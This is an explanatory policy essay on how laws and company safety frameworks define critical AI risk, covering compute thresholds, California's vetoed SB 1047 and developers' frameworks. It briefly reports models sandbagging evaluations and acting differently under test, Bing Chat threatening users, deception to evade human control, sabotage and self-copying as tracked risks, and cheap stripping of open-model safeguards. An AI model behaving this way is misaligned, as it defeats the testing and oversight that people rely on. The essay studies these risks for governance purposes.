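# Defining critical AI risk and enforcing safeguards on frontier AI models

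## What a law on severe AI risk has to define

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation, whereas older AI systems did a single job, such as filtering spam. Since 2023 the US federal government, the European Union and several American states have written or proposed special rules for the companies that build frontier models. The rules aim to prevent severe harm, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help or a model carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid. Their drafters have had no settled vocabulary to start from. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreement among existing definitions of "frontier AI". Some are based on how a model compares with its competitors, and others on dangerous abilities or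 computing power.

The rules cover only a few developers partly because only a few can build such models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff, and says this cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Independent researchers cannot afford to rebuild one to check a company's claims. Developers also know things outsiders don't, such as which safety problems came up in training, and they have stronger models in-house than any they offer to the public. Competition gives them a reason to release quickly, while much of the damage from a bad release would fall on other people.

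Another motive, common in regulation, is to keep the rules proportionate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with banking, where the Federal Reserve gives heightened scrutiny to US banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models.

### The five choices

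A law on severe AI risk has to define what harm it aims to prevent, whom it covers, what they must do, how someone checks that they have done it, and what happens if they have not. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded, illustrates all five elements. The harm was a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety (Federal Register, 2023). The order covered companies whose models exceeded a set threshold of computing power. They had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The government relied on the companies' own reports to check compliance. The reporting section set no penalty of its own and rested on the Defense Production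 Act, an older statute that gives the president powers over industry.

A weak choice at one step can make the later steps ineffective. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the standard example, let employers decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found widespread "null compliance" with the law. An employer that decides it is exempt publishes nothing, so the regulator has no document to check and no violation to punish, even if the rules on verification and enforcement are well written.

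Frontier AI rules have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the US order and the EU AI Act both relied on developers' own figures for computing power. Neither provided an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to detect whether a company had split one large training run into several smaller ones that each stayed under the threshold.

A duty about how to handle training data also comes too late to matter if a company doesn't learn that the law covers it until its model is on the market. A loose definition of harm undermines the reporting that depends on it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that in other industries, overly broad criteria for reportable incidents have buried the important reports among trivial ones.

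### Outcome, capability and proxy

Drafters have three main ways to define the danger. One is by outcome, in deaths or dollars. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 used more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An outcome definition is the closest to what the public cares about, and a court can apply it after a disaster. Before a disaster, though, somebody has to judge how likely the outcome is, with little or no record of similar events. Bengio and colleagues note that the safety frameworks AI companies publish typically lack explicit numerical limits on acceptable risk, which nuclear power and aviation have.

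A definition by capability is based on what a model can do. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, uses this kind of definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a classified benchmarking process that tests a model's cyber capabilities, and under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. This approach lets a government act before anyone is hurt, but it requires reliable tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that some have underperformed in evaluations. Test results are also available only after the developer has trained the model. General tests have gaps too, because a system trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one field and still score poorly overall, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes.

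The remaining option is for the law to use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to accompany danger, such as the developer's revenue or the computing power used in training. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a less direct one.

Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its capabilities but used a proxy, a threshold number of computing operations, to trigger the reporting duty. The definition gave three examples of capabilities: substantially helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

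### What 10^25 and 10^26 measure

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit the patterns in a very large body of data. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as one multiplication. 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations, and 10^26 is ten times that.

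Both figures are total numbers of operations, though they are easy to mistake for speeds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) makes this mistake at one point in its bill analysis *SB 53*, giving the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations per second. Executive Order 14110 also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, which was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in just under twelve days.

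The 10^26 figure began in that order as a stopgap. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order is no longer in force, but SB 1047 and SB 53 both adopted its 10^26 figure. The EU AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25, as a sign of what it calls systemic risk.

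Fixed compute thresholds become outdated in two ways. First, more models cross them as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Second, capability now depends less on the operations that the laws count. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind (itself a frontier developer), explains why. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers now get large gains from relatively little later training in step-by-step reasoning. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for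 about 3% of the compute. Rules that count only the small model's training run miss the compute used to train the large one.

A model can also do better if it gets more computing time for each answer, which is known as inference scaling. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds ignore this practice.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) concludes from this history that policymakers defined the frontier by what they could measure, when they should have looked at effects in real use. Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only tells the regulator which models to test, and that the tests then determine whether there is cause for concern. Epoch AI concedes that developers can estimate compute before training begins, that others can audit it afterwards, and that it allows comparison between companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that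 without a threshold regulators would have to test everyone, and that start-ups would bear the cost. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats the threshold as an initial filter that other measures should complement. That seems right as far as it goes, but a filter still has to catch the dangerous models, and this one is most likely to miss highly capable models that are cheap to train.

### The California report on thresholds

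The *California Report* has the fullest treatment of the problem, and its argument applies to more than compute thresholds. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold puts a developer either in or out. A threshold also needs a number, so people tend to base it on what they can measure, even where the underlying risk is hard to measure. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" for that reason. They sort possible thresholds into those based on the developer (such as headcount), the cost (training compute or money), the model (test results) and its impact (number of users). For each, they ask how early a developer can know that it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, whether people agree on the method, and whether an outsider can verify the answer.

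No candidate does well on all three. Compute is known early, but outsiders can confirm it only if they can monitor the machines. Outsiders can rerun a test of dangerous capabilities, but only once the model exists, and experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust. User numbers come later still, and the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn them.

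They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare start-ups can reasonably be based on company size, while one meant to prevent misuse should be based on what the model can do. They caution against using generic measures of company size to judge danger, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a highly influential model, and because a headcount rule would cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. They would accept compute as a first screen that is easy to apply, but never as the only test. They also want regulators to be able to replace the metric itself, since adjusting the threshold does not help once the metric has stopped tracking capability.

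### The evidence dilemma

Every one of these choices depends on knowledge of the danger, but lawmakers have to decide before they know much. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Models improve from month to month, legislation usually takes years, and evidence about risks is slow to appear. A government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts early, or leave the public exposed to preventable harm if it waits for conclusive evidence.

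Opponents of SB 1047 made the clearest political case for waiting for evidence before regulating during the fight over the bill in 2024. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom made a narrower objection in his veto message, which the Assembly committee reprints. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

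This rests on a principle that Bommasani and sixteen co-authors had proposed in an article that year: the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence of risk should be. They tie it to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Restricting a model that adds no risk hinders innovation without improving safety.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high bar of this kind favours inaction, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the product but never published an account of what went wrong. Some harms are difficult to study in a laboratory, and unprecedented ones leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew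 nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. They add that estimates of future marginal risk will always be speculative to some degree, so a rule that requires firm estimates before it applies may never apply. They also recall that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to put off regulation. That history shows that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but it does not establish that those who make the demand about AI are doing so.

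Their remedy relies on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how developers do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk is a poor reason for a ban, but they consider it a good reason to make companies document, test and disclose, because this is how the risk comes to be understood.

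On this point the two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, remarking that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm. They recommend public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests another approach, in which companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often, much as they release software. The camps disagree mainly about measures that commit a government more deeply, such as forbidding a company to release a model. In May 2025, for example, the developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them to keep it from helping people with basic technical training make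 weapons of mass destruction. That uncertainty is reason enough to act if the law requires proof of safety before release, but not if it requires proof of danger before the state intervenes.

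## California's vetoed SB 1047: critical harm and a duty of reasonable care

In 2024 California nearly required safeguards before anyone had proved that a model was dangerous. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have made developers of the largest models write a safety plan before training, assess each model before release and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Much of the public argument concerned wording that the legislature had already changed, so this section starts with the final text.

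### What counted as critical harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined critical harm as any of four kinds of disaster caused or "materially enabled" by a covered model, or by a copy or modified version of one. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that resulted in mass casualties. The second was cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that resulted in mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The third was the same level of casualties or damage from a model acting with limited human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth was any other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass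 casualties", but SB 53 later set a number.

The bill excluded harms to which the model made little difference. These included harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a larger piece of software if the model had contributed nothing material to it. The drafters struggled to write this test of marginal risk. An earlier version covered only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. In its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could as easily have used a knife. The committee narrowed the exclusion to publicly accessible information, but called its own solution imperfect, partly because information found online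 might have come from another advanced AI.

The August amendments added the words "ordinary person" to the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains them with the example of a model that pieces together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers. The papers are public, but only a specialist could combine them, so the harm would still count as critical harm. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

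### Which models the bill covered

Until 2027, a "covered model" meant one that both used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. When the Assembly committee wrote its analysis, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

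From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have revised the computing figures every year. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation, and only the legislature could have changed them in any other way. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the cost condition as a protection for smaller companies, which would eventually be able to pass 10^26 as computing became cheaper. The Assembly committee recognised that the condition would also have prevented the agency from bringing 10^26 models under the law if they cost less than $100 million to train, even if they proved dangerous.

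According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill's March draft also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. Dropping that clause made it easier for a company to know whether the bill applied to it, but excluded capable models that were cheap to train.

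### The developer's duties

Under SB 1047, a developer's obligations would have begun before training. The bill required the developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that set out its safeguards, testing procedure and conditions for a shutdown, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. It also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the Attorney General the full one on request. The bill let companies decide the details of these measures.

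The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited both release and such use, including internal deployment. An earlier draft had told developers only to "refrain" from release. The Assembly committee checked the dictionary definition, concluded that the draft arguably banned nothing, and substituted an explicit prohibition.

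SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to examine each developer's compliance every year from January 2026. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and it would have banned retaliation against employees who reported violations.

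### Who would have enforced it

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits, and no agency would have licensed models or approved them in advance. Early drafts created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' certifications and advise on violations. The August amendments removed the division and gave its work on thresholds and audit rules to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

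The bill's main penalty for developers was a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, those limits come to about $10 million and $30 million. Both are small compared with a $500 million disaster, although the Attorney General could also have sought compensation and punitive damages. Auditors and cluster operators could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for a series of related violations.

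A developer would have owed this penalty only if its violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for this change. The final bill attached the condition to the civil penalty and listed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop something, as a separate remedy. It was therefore less restrictive than Brookings suggests in saying that the Attorney General could not sue over careless practices until a critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Calvin notes that California courts grant an injunction only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. A company that published a worthless protocol might therefore have faced a court order if the danger was serious enough, but it would not have been fined for the protocol until harm or an imminent threat followed.

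### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The standard that developers had to meet changed twice between March and August 2024. Under the March draft, a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training. It had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, with a margin for later modifications. By June the exemption required "reasonable assurance" instead. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model to know whether it was exempt, but could not train a model to test until it knew. This was an overstatement, since a developer without the exemption could still train under the full set of duties. But it was odd to require a finding about a model that did not yet exist, and the Assembly committee removed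 the exemption.

A safety protocol still had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August the legislature replaced this requirement with a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model.

The two phrases require different proof. Under an assurance standard, a developer would have needed evidence strong enough to justify confidence that the risk was acceptable. If the available tests could not provide that evidence, hard work and good intentions would not have been enough. Under a care standard, a developer that tested as thoroughly as a reasonable company would, and acted on the results, would have complied even if its model later contributed to a disaster. The burden of proof probably shifts as well. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured party has to produce evidence that the defendant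 fell short, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, and the Attorney General would presumably have carried a similar burden.

Reasonable care is the general standard of American negligence law and already applies to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts applying it consider precedent and expert opinion, and generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. SB 1047 would have added four considerations, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other protocols would have put pressure on the weakest company,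 but would have done little if the whole industry tested its models poorly.

Brookings expected the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care to reduce safety rigour but increase legal certainty, since reasonable care, unlike reasonable assurance, has hundreds of years of precedent.

### Whether the bill demanded a guarantee

Opponents often said SB 1047 required developers to prove that no possible use of their models would cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that budding coders would have to predict every use of their models. The accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

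Brookings checked these claims against the text, and they misdescribed the bill. When the Caltech letter appeared, the bill required reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Perjury means knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified, and the August amendments removed the perjury clause anyway. The bill would have applied to Li's coders only if they spent more than $10 million on computing power.

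A weaker version of this argument is more convincing. The June text defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not, so a developer could not tell how much testing would be enough. The final text also left one duty without a reasonable-care standard. It banned release whenever an unreasonable risk existed, with no exception for a developer that had looked carefully and missed the risk. A court might have applied the ban less strictly, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what precautions were available, but the wording also allowed a stricter reading.

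### Open-weight models and their derivatives

The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so the shutdown duty alarmed supporters of open-weight models more than any other clause. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports Li's argument that the duty would also discourage others from building on a model that might stop working.

The June amendments only partly answered the objection. They limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but put no such limit on "a covered model", and Brookings accepts that this could have caused real confusion. The final version applied the limit to both. The blogger thezvi, who supports the bill, concludes in *Guide to SB 1047* that open models received a special exemption. Their developers did not have to shut down models they did not control, although the public would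 still have no way to recall a dangerous one.

Open-weight developers kept their other duties, which included considering before release what other people might do with the model. Brookings reports that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury could therefore have found it careless to publish a model with dangerous capabilities, even if the developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who backed the bill, argued that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm, which a clause in the terms of service does not prevent.

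Responsibility for modified copies was harder to assign. On thezvi's reading, the original developer was responsible for a copy until someone else's fine-tuning passed the thresholds, after which the fine-tuner was responsible. The Assembly committee doubted that this was workable. Under the computing threshold, the original developer remained responsible even if others added nearly a third as much training as the original model had received. Yet OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

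The August amendments narrowed the original developer's liability to harms that its model had materially enabled. Calvin explains that the developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The amendments may also have accidentally created a gap. The final definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap modifications that Brookings describes. A court could perhaps have avoided this result by treating a lightly altered copy as the covered model itself.

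According to Ramakrishnan, most frontier developers in 2026 keep their weights private and offer access only through a website or programming interface. They can watch for suspicious requests and cut off customers, including those using fine-tuned versions of the model. Developers who release their weights openly give up those controls. Even without SB 1047, the developer of an open-weight model in California owes the ordinary duty of care. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law suits such cases better than product liability, which may not cover many open releases because they involve no commercial sale. Courts in different states may well disagree about when a developer is liable for someone else's misuse of its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that they already disagree about gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

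### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill, including that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected that it would overlook small, specialised models while imposing strict standards on even the most basic functions of large ones. He also said these standards did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

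Distillation and inference scaling support Newsom's point that size is a poor guide to risk, and the $100 million floor would have kept the agency from extending coverage to cheaper models as they became dangerous. The Assembly committee thought it conceivable that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day cause a critical harm. But this is an argument for covering more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. The March draft's clause on similar performance offered one remedy. Size also determined only whether the duties applied. The decision to release depended on the developer's assessment of the risk, so the developer of a large but harmless model would have faced paperwork and audits, but no ban.

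Newsom's point about high-risk settings applies better to harms other than the critical ones SB 1047 covered. A hiring tool or a medical system is dangerous because of its setting, but a person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only an ordinary chatbot. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi makes the related argument that rules about use come too late because nobody can enforce them on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

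Newsom's call for evidence-based rules is harder to dismiss. The 10^26 figure came from a federal stopgap, and the bill's supporters were describing models that were not yet public. But the bill's test records, audits and incident reports would have supplied some of the evidence he wanted. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, his successor bill, SB 53, enacted the disclosure recommendations of the experts Newsom convened.

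### The assumption of foresight

SB 1047 relied on developers to recognise a critical harm before it happened. They had to write the protocol before the model existed, then assess the model before the public had used it and allow for changes other people might make to it later. Successive amendments relaxed these demands. Developers no longer had to rule out hazardous capabilities before training to escape the main duties, or to name their specific tests that early, because, as Calvin explains, testing is often a process of trial and revision. Calvin gives a similar reason for the move to reasonable care, which is that models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

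But reasonable care also requires foresight. Courts do not usually hold a defendant liable for an unforeseeable injury or for unforeseeable misuse by a third party. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that the many public warnings from AI experts and companies make some kinds of misuse foreseeable. A developer that has warned of AI-assisted bioweapons could hardly claim that one was unforeseeable. The researchers also say that foreseeability is a "nebulous and pliable concept", and that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair. The bill's assumption is therefore fairly safe for dangers already described, but much weaker for behaviour that no one has thought to test for. The Institute for Law & AI considered the bill's rules reasonable but, because the capabilities of these systems are unpredictable, wanted to add strict liability, under which developers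 would pay for some harms however careful they had been.

How much a company foresees also depends on how hard it looks. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, because plaintiffs can use what the companies find. SB 1047 required developers to investigate and counted the rigour of the investigation in their favour. For unforeseen harms, it provided only for annual reassessments, incident reports and the ability to shut down copies the developer still controlled. It let companies choose the tests and largely decide which results were too dangerous, and they were already writing their own thresholds.

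## Company safety frameworks: how developers set their own thresholds for critical risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing severe risks and deciding which safeguards apply. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a related statement. However, each company chose its own thresholds.

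Three companies had published safety frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). All the frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California can now fine large developers that violate their own frameworks under SB 53.

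### From risk domain to release decision

Developers start a framework by choosing which risk domains it covers. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports. The three domains that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

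When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it put several dangers in a separate research category because it was still developing tests for them, so they did not yet count as "measurable". They included a model's ability to copy itself and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

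Developers then set capability thresholds in each domain. OpenAI has two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines High as giving novices meaningful help with a known threat, and Critical as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole engineering process without a human.

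Testers then compare the model with the thresholds. They cannot safely find out whether a novice would succeed in building a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment failed. For several of these tests, OpenAI sets the warning level at the score of a strong human expert. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, passed the warning level in three of the four tests for High and in none of the four for Critical. OpenAI therefore treated it as High in biology, but called this a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might lead it to reverse the decision.

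OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development as well for models rated Critical. It allows release once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard doesn't make clear how much assurance would be enough.

### How three companies draw the line

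OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 1047 would have set its damage threshold at $500 million. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Both companies handle legal definitions in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A risk can therefore meet a statute's definition but be too small for the framework that shaped the company's main safety decisions.

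Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these applies to models that help people with basic technical training, and the other to models that help expert teams seek weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The third threshold covers AI systems with so much access and responsibility that they could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe, so it depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. The fourth covers models that could replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

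None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, the domain in which OpenAI reported its first Critical model. The same model could reach the top level at one company without crossing any threshold at the other.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches one when it might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. These levels are therefore closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

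### Why a capability threshold is not a risk estimate

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A capability test measures what a skilled tester can get a model to do. It doesn't measure how many people will attempt misuse or how often the safeguards will stop them.

Take two invented models, A and B, with the same ability in biology. A novice trying to make a weapon succeeds 0.1% of the time alone and 1.1% of the time with either model's full help, so the help adds one percentage point. A successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. Anyone can use model A. Ten people a year try to misuse it in this way, and half of them get past its safeguards. Only vetted laboratories can use model B. One person a year tries to misuse it, with a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. To find the extra deaths to expect each year, multiply the attempts, the chance of getting past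 the safeguards, the added chance of success and the deaths per attack:

Model A: 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 500

Model B: 1 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5

Both models cross the same capability threshold, yet A is a hundred times as dangerous as B. B could quickly become the more dangerous model. If thieves published its weights and ten people a year used it without safeguards, its figure would rise to 1,000.

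Stelling and colleagues describe how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. It then chooses measurable warning signs and pairs each with a measurable level of protection, strict enough to keep the remaining risk below the tolerance. AI companies have mostly adopted the warning signs without the tolerance. They can use the signs to decide when to strengthen their safeguards, but not to show that they have strengthened them enough.

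### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The example counts only marginal risk, meaning the deaths that the model adds, and that number depends on the baseline. SB 1047 used publicly accessible information as its baseline. A company may prefer to compare its model with other AI models already on the market.

Suppose the novice's chance of success starts at 0.1%, and five companies release models one after another, each raising it by 0.2 percentage points over what the earlier models allowed. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.2 points, yet after the fifth release the chance is 1.1%, eleven times the original figure. If every company had promised to add no more than 0.5 points, all five would have kept their promise. If the same limit applied to the total increase over a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first release, the third release would have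 exceeded it, at 0.6 points.

Under its framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that presented a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune. The company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Google DeepMind's framework also makes its adoption of some protections depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

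In any single case, withholding a model protects few people if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so the companies' argument holds when the new model is truly equivalent to an existing one. But the new model may be cheaper or easier to use, and it gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. For each company on each criterion, the researchers recorded a score, their reasons and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

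A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low marks. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, at 75% to 20%. Companies can copy many governance practices from other industries, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reached only 39%, perhaps because some of the methods do not exist yet.

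No company scored above 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Company frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such commitments.

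The scores have limits. They measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality. Siméon Campos, the benchmark's lead author, was also one of the graders. The results predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the company's first-place ranking applies to an older policy.

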